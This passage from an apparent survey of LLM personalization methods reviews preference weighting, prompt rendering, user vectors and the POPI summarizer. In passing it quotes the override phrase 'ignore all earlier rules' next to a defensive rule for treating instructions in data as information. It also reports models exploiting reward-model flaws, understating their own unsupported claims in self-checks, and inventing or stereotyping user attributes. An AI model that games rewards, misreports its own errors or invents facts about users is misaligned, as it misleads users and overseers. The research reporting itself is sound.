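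Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do without trained reward models. They run the generator with and without a description of the preference, such as "use concise language", and compare the probabilities. A token's reward for that preference is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two, the same kind of score that Song and colleagues use for whole texts. The method adds up these rewards as the response grows, and shifts weight towards whichever preference has fallen behind:

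new weight for k ∝ (user's weight for k) · exp( −(reward so far for k) / τ )

The parameter τ controls how far the weights can move. In the example record with τ = 1, the value in the main experiments, brevity's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.46 and detail's rises from 0.3 to 0.54 once brevity's running total is 1 ahead of detail's. The user's numbers are a starting point in this method, and detail can temporarily count for more than brevity.

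The extra computation slows generation. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, their method took 0.16 seconds per token, or 0.12 when the copies of the generator ran in parallel. Rewards-in-Context took 0.05 seconds per token, but needed 3.4 hours of training first.

### The same numbers in an untrained model's prompt

A model that was never trained on preference weights has to interpret text such as "brevity 0.7, detail 0.3". The numbers could be priorities, target levels or shares of the response. Luo and colleagues removed this ambiguity in one of their baselines with a prompt that lists the preferences, gives the weight of each, and explains that a higher weight means a higher priority. They then moved the weights for helpfulness and humour from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.2.

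The untrained models scored well on both objectives, but their results were unevenly spread along the trade-off curve, so changing the preference weights gave only limited control. The results of trained models, including Rewards-in-Context, changed smoothly with the weights, but their scores were generally lower. Luo and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between training and test data lowered these scores, and they found that trained models were more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward models. Their own method spread its results along the curve much better than other untrained methods did, and its scores stayed high.

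They illustrate this with a request for a story about nuclear physics. At a humour weight of 0.3, their method compared the force inside a nucleus to a superhero's grip. At 0.7, it told a story about a Dr. Atom who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy. Rewards-in-Context, also at 0.7, offered to talk about the Big Bang and made no joke. This is a single example that they chose, and all these models are small by 2026 standards. A much larger model may well follow preference weights better, but the experiment didn't test one.

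In the nurse's case, a model that hasn't been trained to follow preference weights will probably respond to the words "brief" and "detailed", but may respond almost the same way to weights of 0.6 and 0.7. An application that depends on that difference needs a method that gives the numbers a defined effect.

### Who chooses the objectives

In the trained systems, developers choose the objectives when they choose the reward models. Rewards-in-Context covered helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and a few measures of summary quality. None of its reward models scored brevity or detail as such, so it would need new training to use the example record. It also has no number that a user could change to get fewer analogies.

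An objective's name can also be misleading. In Gupta and colleagues' summarization experiments, the reward for factual consistency favoured concise summaries, while the reward for overall quality favoured comprehensive ones. A user who raised the weight on factual consistency would therefore tend to get shorter summaries as well.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a related problem with building controls into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Developers who choose a few controls and later need another must repeat pretraining. Their solution is to provide a large set of controls from the start, made by grouping 7,208 features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that separates another model's internal activity into features) into 844 units. During pretraining, each stretch of text came with some units marked as present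 and others as absent. The model receives these marks through a separate channel that the text of the conversation cannot alter. The 3-billion-parameter model steered more strongly than prompting did on comparable open models, and it resisted adversarial prompts that defeated the alternatives.

Each unit is only present, absent or unspecified, so the vocabulary can't directly express an intermediate value such as 0.7. Ordinary descriptions also need to be translated into units. Castillo and colleagues trained a translator and compared its output with settings they had fitted from labelled text. On new concepts, the cosine similarity was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, compared with 0.03 for matching descriptions by meaning.

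Luo and colleagues' method accepts any preference that someone can describe, rather than only those on a fixed list. They acknowledge that the rewards may be unreliable when the generator doesn't understand the description.

### Whether users can state weights

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, assert that users often struggle to find the right weights for a request. They offer no user study, but there is good reason to expect difficulty, because the right weights depend on the scale of the scores, which users never see. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, response A scored higher than response B. If the developers had put detail on a scale three times as wide, the same weights would give A 0.99 and B 1.07, so B would score higher even though the nurse's preferences had not changed.

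Asking the nurse to choose between responses avoids asking for a number, but each question yields little information. A beats B whenever the brevity weight is above 0.5, so if the nurse picks A, we learn only that the weight is between 0.5 and 1, assuming the nurse chooses consistently. He et al. suggest a module that would translate plain-language instructions into weights.

Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict the weights from the request alone. To get its training targets, they score annotators' preferred responses on every objective and convert the scores into weights with a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to one. At a softmax temperature of 1, a preferred response that scores 0.85 points higher for brevity than for detail gives weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

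This infers what mattered from what a good response achieved, but a response may score high on brevity just because brevity was easy. Still, the inferred weights seem to be useful defaults. In a test on general requests, a model trained with them had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.35% against GPT-4o, compared with 44.83% for one trained with equal weights. The method also scored higher than Rewards-in-Context in most comparisons at equal weights, though slightly lower on helpfulness when there were three objectives.

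Liu and colleagues also present a theorem as proof that their method's shortfall from the ideal shrinks to zero with enough data. As stated, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the shortfall, which can shrink to zero even if the shortfall doesn't.

More importantly for personalization, the network's input includes nothing about the user, so the nurse and the schoolchild would get the same weights for the same question. The method is therefore suitable for filling in a missing value, and users who know what they want can still supply their own weights.

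### Combinations unseen in training

He and colleagues tested their model on four random sets of new preference weights and found no obvious loss of quality or control. However, its training had covered weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With two objectives, any new weight is at most 0.05 from one used in training, so the test shows that the model can interpolate between closely spaced weights.

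More objectives make this coverage harder. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 combinations, three allow 66, five allow 1,001 and ten allow 92,378. Most combinations of ten objectives would not appear in training, so results for two objectives are weak evidence of how well a model would follow them.

Target scores add a different risk, because a user can request a combination of scores that no response can achieve. Under the p = ∞ conversion, equal weights for brevity and detail become a request for the maximum of both, but a very short answer can't be exhaustive. The extra training data in Rewards-in-Context prepares the model for demanding targets but doesn't remove this conflict.

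Luo and colleagues tested larger numbers of preferences without training. They gave models two to ten randomly drawn preferences per request, and a judge model rated the response on each preference from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 4.31 with two preferences to 2.97 with ten when the preferences were simply listed in the prompt, and from 4.33 to 3.15 with their decoding method. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, since randomly drawn preferences can contradict each other.

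## How structured variables are turned into text

In Gupta and colleagues' method, training gives a prefix such as "Brevity: 0.7" a defined effect. An ordinary frozen generator has had no such training, so an application has to put the record into words that the model already understands. We can treat this step, rendering, as a function R from records to text:

z = R(u), after which the generator draws y from p(y | x, R(u))

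R does the job of f in the two-step model when the signals are already tidy variables. The generator reads only R(u), so if two records produce the same text, no generator can treat those two users differently. In the notation of the loss derived earlier, where c is the user's choice and q is the request with its two candidate responses:

I(c; R(u) | q) ≤ I(c; u | q)

Rendering therefore cannot add information about what the user would choose. It can still help, because the inequality applies to all the information in a text, including information the model can't use. A model may be able to use "prefers short answers" better than "0.7". Rendering can also do harm, because R may add claims that are not in the record. For example, if R adds that the nurse is "busy", the text contains no extra information about the nurse, but the response may still change.

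### Three renderings of the example record

The simplest R pastes the fields into the prompt unchanged. A fixed template has a prepared sentence for each value. A third kind of R asks another language model to write a profile. For the example record, the results might look like this:

| Rendering | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Pasted fields | profession: nurse; reading_level: 4; brevity: 0.7; detail: 0.3; humour: null |
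| Fixed template | Write for a nurse. Use fairly difficult language. Keep answers short, even at some cost in detail. |
| Written profile | The user is a busy nurse who is comfortable with clinical language and wants short, no-nonsense answers. |

Suppose the nurse asks for a leaflet about insulin for newly diagnosed patients.

Almost any leaflet would fit the pasted fields. They don't specify that the reading scale stops at 5 or that 5 is the hard end, and the level could describe either the nurse or the leaflet. However, pasting the fields keeps all the information, so a program could recover the record from the text. Adding a field also doesn't require writing a new sentence.

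A model that read the template's text literally would write the wrong leaflet, one in difficult language for a nurse. The template's advantage is that it always produces the same sentences from the same record, so a developer can read them all before release and correct the bad ones. It also leaves out the humour field, which is unset, so the model uses its default.

The written profile describes the nurse without specifying how the leaflet should be written, so a model may well write it for patients. But the profile omits the reading level and adds details that are not in the record. Comfort with clinical language is a reasonable guess from the job. "Busy" is invented, and "no-nonsense" comes close to ruling out jokes, although the humour field was blank. A second run might produce different guesses. Developers can train the model that writes the profile, but they cannot read every profile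 in advance.

A system can also rewrite the request itself to suit the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had a model convert a short user description, such as that of a novice Python student, into a structured profile, and then rewrite programming problems to suit that profile. A judge model compared responses to the problems from the same user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate over the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 3% on the original problems and 77% on the personalized ones. Rewording the problems without adding anything about the user gave 6%, so the change came from the profile. The disadvantage of this method is that developers can't easily separate the user information from the request afterwards.

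### Descriptions, commands and position

A prompt can describe the user ("The user is a nurse") or give the model a command based on that description ("Don't define clinical terms"). If the prompt only describes the user, the model has to work out what to change for each request. A command makes that decision in advance, so it can fail on requests the developer didn't foresee. For example, the nurse might ask for a leaflet for patients, who may need the clinical terms defined. A conditional command, such as "Don't define clinical terms in answers meant for the user," is a compromise.

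A command's authority also depends on where it appears, so "keep answers short" in the developer's message outranks a request from the nurse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the model should follow the spirit of a higher instruction as well as its letter. A developer who writes "keep answers short" would probably still let the nurse have a full account on request, but the model has to infer that from the three-word instruction.

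In consumer products, style settings and preset personas mostly rank near the bottom of the instruction hierarchy, below platform and developer instructions that users can neither read nor change, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). A nurse who sets a preference for brevity may therefore get long answers because one of those instructions overrides it, and have no way to find out why.

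The format of the text can matter too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes a rule that the model must by default treat any instructions inside quoted text or common data formats such as JSON as information. This is sensible, because a user could type "ignore all earlier rules" into the profession field. But a developer who pastes the record as JSON then needs to add a sentence outside it explaining what the model should do with the values.

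The fields of a record have no order, so turning them into text requires choosing one. The four set fields of the example record can appear in 24 orders. The choice can matter because, under OpenAI's rule, the later of two conflicting instructions in the same role overrides the earlier one. A model given "Be brief. Cover every detail." should therefore cover every detail, and if the sentences are reversed, it should be brief. A template fixes the order, so the effect of order is the same each time, but the order can still favor some fields over others.

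Describing a user in a prompt can also act as an instruction to use the description. People rarely mention their job unless it matters, and language models learned from text that people wrote. A line saying that the user is a nurse therefore probably leads the model to use that fact, even when the request is to convert miles to kilometres. Jang and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, since models became more inclined to apply a stored preference once they were told that they would have to write a response. Many prompts also explicitly tell the model to personalize.

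### The loss from using words for numbers

Templates often replace a number with an adverb. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, a study of text rewriting, scale each attribute from 0 to 1 and use "slightly" for a change below 0.2, "much" for one above 0.5, and no modifier in between. For formality, this gives:

| Requested increase | Text in the prompt |
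|---|---|
| 0.19 | make this slightly more formal |
| 0.21 | make this more formal |
| 0.49 | make this more formal |
| 0.51 | make this much more formal |

Requests for 0.21 and 0.49 produce the same instruction, although the second is more than twice as large. Requests for 0.19 and 0.21 produce different instructions, even though they are almost the same. If a model responds to "more formal" with a change of 0.35, the middle of the band, it misses both 0.21 and 0.49 by 0.14. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the prompt doesn't include the requested number.

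The boundaries also magnify small errors. Suppose a system estimates the nurse's setting from past conversations, and the estimates scatter evenly around 0.20. Only about half of them will produce "slightly", even though the nurse's preference never changed.

Chang and colleagues account for this loss by sorting both the requested and the achieved change into these bands before scoring a response. A change of 0.21 then counts as a perfect answer to a request for 0.49. This scoring is fair because the model was never given the exact number, but a user who wanted a change of 0.49 still gets less than half of it.

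Finer bands reduce the loss. If a range of 1 is split into k equal bands, a model that always targets the middle of the band is off by at most 1/(2k), so five bands give a maximum error of 0.1. Finer bands help only if the model treats "slightly", "somewhat" and "fairly" as different amounts. The reading level has only five values, so a template can avoid any loss by giving each level its own sentence, preferably with an example of a text at that level.

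Weights lose information in a different way. "Prefers brevity to detail" is true of every brevity weight above 0.5, so the nurse, at 0.7, and a colleague, at 0.95, would get the same sentence even though they can prefer different responses. Response A from the first section scored 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail. Suppose response C is a single line that scores 1.0 for brevity and 0.1 for detail. A has the higher weighted score for the nurse (0.75 to 0.73), but C has the higher one for the colleague (0.96 to 0.88). The sentence alone doesn't give a generator enough information to choose between them.

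### Connotations and stereotypes

Words for styles usually stand for several qualities at once. OpenAI spells out what each of ChatGPT's base styles includes. "Professional" means formal, polished language and business jargon. "Friendly" is warm and chatty, and it also brings up trade-offs and sometimes asks clarifying questions. "Efficient" is concise and plain, with occasional citations. A user who picks Friendly for its warmth therefore also gets a different way of giving advice. When a developer writes "be professional" in a template, the model has to infer which qualities that includes from its own associations.

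Attributes also carry associations, which are about groups of people. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which models were given only coarse demographic attributes and had to answer surveys as a person with those attributes would. The answers were consistently biased and too uniform to reflect the differences between individuals. Helping a nurse is a different task from simulating one, but both require the model to infer what a particular person is like from a single word, which it associates mostly with what people have written about nurses in general.

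### Missing values and invented facts

Most real records leave most fields blank, and a generator told to personalize may fill them in. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Personalization Mirage*. Their 150 personas each have a profile of 15 attributes, but the 12 models they tested saw only three casual statements per persona. For example, one persona works as a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over the coffee. The statements typically covered an occupation and one or two hobbies, leaving about 12 attributes unmentioned.

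Each model carried out six tasks for every persona. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and sorted them into four classes. Grounded claims restate what the user said, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. Stereotype claims rely on the user's group or occupation, and fabricated claims have no basis. The last two classes count as over-inference. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge about whether a claim was over-inferred in 95.0% of cases.

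Over-inference made up between 35.1% and 48.7% of each model's claims, with an average of 41.6%. It varied more by task than by model:

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write me a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses me most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
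| Write my dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift for me | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because a model asked to describe a home it has never seen has to guess. The judge also counted claims as unsupported when the request itself implied them, such as a wish to meet someone in a dating profile. The gift task is closer to an everyday request, and more than a quarter of the claims there still had no support.

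The wording of the system prompt may have contributed. It listed the three facts, followed by "Use this knowledge to help the user. Be specific and personalized". This instructed the models to personalize from very little information, and Sun and colleagues did not test a version without this instruction. When they asked the models directly to list what the facts supported, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. The models could evidently be careful about the evidence, but they were much less careful when writing a letter or a profile.

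The personas also allow a test of stereotyping. A third of them fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, a third go against them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rest are neutral. Over-inference was 44.8% for the stereotypical personas, 43.9% for the neutral ones and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones. Most of the gap between the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical personas came from stereotype claims, which fell from 12.7% to 7.6%. Including a fact that contradicts the stereotype seems to reduce such claims, but a variable like "nurse" on its own doesn't supply one.

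Invented values do more damage once a system stores them. In a pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had each model update a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. The prompt discouraged deletions, so some growth was inevitable, but it let a model remove an entry that a new message contradicted. No model was seen doing this. One profile still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If R later renders that profile into a prompt, the guess will look like something the user said.

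A system could use a model's checks of its own claims to decide which responses to review, but not to decide which model to trust. Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its claims as over-inferred, while the judge labeled 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 labeled 58.2% of its own, compared with the judge's 43.1%. For most models, though, self-checks were fairly good at identifying which of their own responses had the most unsupported claims.

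Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred from evidence, or generated without evidence. They did not test whether this reduces invention, but it would at least let R leave out the unsupported items. If the humour field is blank, R can omit it or write "The user has not given a preference about humour". Including the sentence distinguishes a blank field from a choice of the default, but it also means mentioning humour in every prompt.

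### Tone settings and custom instructions in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT combines a base style, menus that set traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to More, Default or Less, free-text custom instructions, and a memory of past conversations. OpenAI publishes a short explanation of each menu setting, and these explanations show how much detail a template can add to a variable with only three values. "More" emoji means only "slightly more", while "More" enthusiasm means more excitement, curiosity and active interest. "Less" emoji means a few in chatty replies and none in informational ones. "Less" warmth and "Less" enthusiasm both include the condition that the response must not become shorter, but the "More" settings for these traits have no such condition.

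Two limits on the base style would help with the nurse's leaflet. According to OpenAI, the style applies to how ChatGPT talks to the user, not to the emails, code or résumés it writes on request. A saved memory that conflicts with the style, such as a preference for serious responses, may also override it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes custom instructions as anything the user would like ChatGPT to "consider". They can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI also uses them in training, to teach models to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as "direct guidance", whereas memory develops from conversations and other sources. The older version of memory keeps a list of separate items. The newer one continually updates a broader summary, so the text describing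 a user can change without the user editing anything.

Anthropic has been moving from menus to free text. Its *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguishes instructions, which give context and guidance for a whole account or a single project, from styles, which control only format and delivery. *Styles are moving to skills* announces that Anthropic is removing the styles menu and its Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. Styles that users made themselves become skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that a user switches on. Anthropic suggests that anyone who doesn't want to use skills can describe the same tone in their general instructions. A nurse who used to choose Concise would then write the text that Anthropic used to supply.

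People don't always describe their preferences clearly. "I like short answers" could mean fewer points or fewer words on each. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give a similar example: someone who enjoys tennis articles might follow the professional circuit or might want a better serve. They had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences for five minutes, and the answers often let it predict a person's decisions better than a paragraph the person had written unaided.

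### What the companies disclose about the final prompt

Anthropic gives the clearest account of how a setting becomes text in the case of Claude Code, its programming tool. It explains that the text of an output style becomes part of the system prompt, which the tool reads once at the start of a session, so a change of style has no effect until the user clears the conversation or starts a new one. Users can write a style as a plain text file, so they know exactly what the model receives from it.

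Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives the version of the core system prompt that the Claude apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for other chats. One of the published prompts mentions that people can state preferences about tone, formatting and features under "user preferences", so that Claude can point users to the setting.

OpenAI discloses less. Its *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", as with custom instructions, which suggests that both reach the model as text. OpenAI tells developers who want the effect of custom instructions to use system messages, and its *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises them to define a personality in the system or developer prompt, much like ChatGPT's presets. But OpenAI's help articles on these settings don't give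 the exact text, its order or its role. The published explanation of "More" warmth may or may not be the sentence that the model reads. Users also can't reconstruct the prompt from the sources that ChatGPT sometimes lists below a response, because OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

Neumann and colleagues found that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, partly to protect proprietary methods and to make safeguards harder to evade. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. xAI, which develops Grok, is at least a partial exception, since Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits made to a Grok prompt in July 2025 from one of the company's public repositories.

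This secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from testing a commercial setting. If ChatGPT becomes wordier at "More" warmth from one month to the next, OpenAI may have changed the model or only the prompt text for that setting, and outsiders can't tell which from the responses alone. Developers who build on the API can save the rendered prompt text alongside each response, which lets them compare two wordings on the same model.

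## Learned user vectors and learned text summaries

A template needs a record that someone has already filled in. When an application has only raw signals, developers can train the inference function f to turn those signals into z, either a vector or a short text. The text goes in the prompt, while a vector can enter the model at several points.

### Vectors in the reward model

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, keep the user vector out of the generator. Their reward model gives each response B scores instead of one, and each user has B weights, none of them negative, that sum to one:

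r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

This is a weighted sum, like the one of brevity and detail, but training finds the scores R₁ to R_B instead of a person choosing and naming them. It fits the scores and every user's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model on many people's comparisons. Users therefore don't have to specify their own weights, which Bose and colleagues think they would struggle to do. For a new user, the system keeps the score functions fixed and fits only the weights, so it needs few comparisons.

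Estimates based on very few comparisons can be extreme. Suppose two learned scores happen to measure brevity and detail, and the nurse's only recorded choice is response A (0.9 and 0.4) over response B (0.5 and 0.8). The gap between the two rewards is 0.8w₁ − 0.4, which grows with w₁, so the best fit is w₁ = 1. That describes a user who cares only about brevity. If the nurse also chose the more detailed response from a second pair that differed by the same amounts, the estimate would return to 0.5.

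*PAL* (2024) represents a user as an ideal point, a weighted mix of prototype points that all users share. Responses score higher the closer they are to the ideal point. PAL can therefore represent a nurse's preference for two-sentence answers over both single words and full pages. LoRe can also represent this preference if its learned scores allow it. For example, if a single word gets 1 and 0 on two learned scores, a full page gets 0 and 1, and a two-sentence answer gets 0.7 on both, equal weights rank the two-sentence answer highest. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the request, and Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula.

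A reward model only scores responses, so these vectors need a further step to affect the output. The system can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or it can use the weights to combine generators that developers trained on the separate scores.

### Vectors in the generator's input

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. In *Embedding-to-Prefix*, Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025) add one more list, called a "soft token", in front of the request. The model processes it like any other token, although it doesn't correspond to a word. The researchers work at Spotify, which already computes vectors that summarize what people listen to, and they train a small network to convert a user's vector into the soft token. The language model, Llama 3.2 3B, stays frozen.

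Their experiments include a useful control, in which the generator gets the soft token of a randomly chosen user:

| Task and measure | No user information | Random user's token | Right user's token | Text description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: perplexity (lower is better) | 45.40 | 26.56 | 24.67 | 30.00 |
| News headlines: overlap with a reference | 14.66 | 14.79 | 16.75 | not tested |
| Music: change in predicted engagement | baseline | +5.0% | +12.9% | not tested |
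| Podcasts: change in hit rate | baseline | +0.7% | +2.2% | +10.3% |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real next line of a conversation. Another user's token produced about 91% of the improvement, so the trained network must have mostly given the generator general information about these dialogues. On headlines, by contrast, almost all of the gain depended on having the right user. For podcasts, 41 tokens of text about a user's favourite artists and demographics worked much better than the vector. Combining the two worked best, at +13.7%, so the vector held some information that the text did not.

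*LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* also attaches a user vector to the input, but computes it from the user's whole written history. All users share the network that computes the vector, so a new user needs no separate training. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) instead learns a prefix of several soft tokens for each user and adds a second prefix computed from the request and the user's past records. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* trains the language model together with the user model instead of keeping the language model frozen.

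Song and colleagues compared their own vector and Persona-Plug's with written profiles on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. The vectors helped most in predicting a user's product ratings, where the average error was 0.435 with a written profile, 0.339 with Persona-Plug and 0.332 with their method. They made little difference on news headlines, where overlap with the user's own text was 0.164 with the written profile, 0.158 with Persona-Plug and 0.167 with their method. Some of the gain on ratings may come from training on the task, which teaches a model how people rate products in general.

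### Steering vectors

A steering vector enters in the middle of the network. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Steering adds a vector v to the activations h of a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. To compute v for the nurse, a developer could run the model on answers the nurse preferred and answers the nurse rejected, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The model's parameters don't change.

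The difference between the averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups. If the nurse's preferred answers were mostly about drugs, v would push later answers towards drugs as well as brevity. Using pairs of answers to the same request removes much of this problem, because both answers share a topic. If the user has made few comparisons, a model can write the contrasting answers, but v then depends on that model's guess about what the user likes.

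### How POPI trains its summarizer

Chen and colleagues train f to write text. Their summarizer and generator both start as Llama 3.2 3B, and the first stage of training changes only the summarizer:

1. The summarizer reads a user's signals and writes eight different summaries.
2. For each summary, the frozen generator computes the probabilities of the user's preferred and dispreferred responses, with and without the summary in the prompt.
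3. Each summary gets a reward equal to minus the DPO loss.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the summaries with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The summarizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples the words it writes, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass gradients through sampling. Chen and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each summary's reward with those of other summaries sampled for the same input.

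Suppose one summary raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 40 and that of the dispreferred response by 10. With β = 0.01, the value used on ELIX, its reward is log σ(0.01 × 30) ≈ −0.55. A second summary raises both by 25, so its reward is log σ(0) ≈ −0.69, the same as for an empty summary. A summary therefore gets a higher reward than an empty one only if it increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the dispreferred response.

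A KL penalty also keeps the summarizer close to its starting point, which helps the summaries stay readable. The optional second stage freezes the summarizer and trains the generator on the same loss, with the summaries in its prompt.

The earlier method *RLPF* (2024) also used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer. It rewarded summaries that helped a frozen model predict a user's next activity, and included a separate reward for length. POPI has no length term, yet its ELIX summaries shrank from 400–700 tokens to about 50. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because training does little to reward keeping text that doesn't predict preferences. The exact length is sensitive to the KL penalty, however. Halving the penalty gave summaries of 198 tokens, and multiplying it by 2.5 gave 132.

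### POPI's results

Besides ELIX, with its five education levels, Chen and colleagues tested two other datasets with simulated users. Review has reviews that vary in sentiment and conciseness, and Roleplay has detailed personas. The signals were four comparisons per user, or eight for Roleplay. GPT-4o judged each response against one from an unpersonalized model, and it was given the user's true persona, which the summarizer and generator never saw. The win rates were:

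| Generator | User information | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Raw comparisons | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Frozen | Untrained summary | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Frozen | POPI summary | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Tuned | Raw comparisons | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Tuned | Untrained summary | 40.4% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Tuned | LoRe vector | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| Tuned | PAL vector (two versions) | 51.3%, 51.7% | 78.7%, 78.4% | 28.4%, 33.0% |
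| Tuned | POPI summary | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

With a frozen generator, POPI's summaries outperformed the raw comparisons on all three datasets and were much shorter, averaging 53 tokens on ELIX against 3,175. On Roleplay, putting the raw comparisons in the prompt gave worse responses than including nothing about the user.

The trained summaries must have had better content, because brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained summarizer to be brief, its ELIX summaries fell from 536 tokens to 79, but their win rate only rose from 47.4% to 47.5%. For one simulated child, the trained summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", whereas the untrained summarizer produced generic remarks about tone and depth.

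Tuning the generator on ELIX raised its accuracy at identifying the preferred response in held-out pairs from 71.5% to 80.1%, but the win rate barely changed. Evidently, making a generator better at ranking responses does not always improve the responses it writes.

POPI also beat the LoRe and PAL vectors on every dataset, though its lead over LoRe on Roleplay was within the margin of error. Text has an advantage in this comparison because a language model can already interpret "simple definitions" but must learn from the training data how to interpret a vector. The comparison also doesn't test LoRe and PAL as intended, because both were designed as reward models and Chen and colleagues instead fed the LoRe and PAL vectors to the generator as a special token. Each result comes from a single training run, so the reported margins of error don't include variation between runs.

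The trained summaries also worked with eight generators not used in training, including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini. Average win rates over each generator's own unpersonalized responses were 70.8% on ELIX, 79.9% on Review and 52.6% on Roleplay. With raw comparisons in place of summaries, the averages were 63.1%, 62.9% and 43.0%. The benefit varied between generators, especially on Roleplay. On ELIX, the trained 3B summarizer did better than an untrained 90B one, whose summaries averaged 64.0%.

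### AlignX and its 90 preference dimensions

AlignX is a dataset of forum discussions with signals about each user, which combine demographic facts, the user's own posts and past comparisons. Its creators also reduced each user's signals to a direction along 90 handcrafted preference dimensions, which resemble the variables in the example record but are far more numerous. The dataset has no personas for a judge to read, so Chen and colleagues measured how often z moved the generator towards the preferred response in held-out pairs.

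POPI's summaries scored about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the original signals on all four test sets with a frozen generator, but 2 to 3.5 points lower with a tuned one. On the test set with mixed signals, for example, the tuned generator scored 71.1% with the summaries and 74.6% with the original signals. Where the signals were demographic facts, the summaries were longer than the facts, at 188 tokens against 105.

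Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two-stage design. The first stage rewards only information that the untrained generator can already use, so the summarizer may discard details that a tuned generator could have learned to use, and the second stage can't recover them.

Results for the 90 dimensions support a similar conclusion. On the mixed test set with a frozen generator, POPI's summaries of the dimensions scored 56.6%, against 52.0% for the dimensions themselves. After the generator was tuned, the dimensions scored 74.4%, untrained summaries 70.6% and POPI's summaries 69.5%. On the other three test sets, trained and untrained summaries were almost tied after tuning. Training the summarizer therefore helped when the generator was frozen, but not after it was tuned.

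### Training the summarizer and the reader together

An obvious remedy is to alternate between the two stages, so that the summarizer can learn what the improved generator is able to use. Chen and colleagues tried this on ELIX with 1B models:

| Training | Summary length | Win rate, frozen generator | Win rate, tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 223 tokens | 52.5% | 58.1% |
| Alternating | 2,048 tokens | 17.0% | 54.6% |

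When the generator is frozen, a summary earns a reward only if an ordinary model can use it. If the generator is training too, it can adapt to whatever the summarizer writes, so long or oddly worded summaries no longer lower the reward. The two models can end up sharing a code that other models can't use. When Chen and colleagues gave the summaries from alternating training to the original generator, its responses were much worse than unpersonalized ones.

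The summaries averaged 2,047.95 tokens. A common limit on output length is 2,048, so nearly every summary probably ran until the program cut it off. If so, the summarizer no longer ended its summaries on its own, which is a more basic failure than including too much detail.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, had more success with alternating training. In their method, PLUS, a reward model reads the summary and predicts which of two responses the user prefers. The summarizer earns more when that prediction improves, and the reward model then trains on the new summaries. On a dataset of simulated users who each prefer either helpfulness or honesty, the accuracy was:

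| Summarizer | Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B | Trained 0.5B | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | Trained 3B | 59.3% |
| Trained 3B | Trained 0.5B | 69.4% |
| None (true preference given) | Trained 0.5B | 69.1% |

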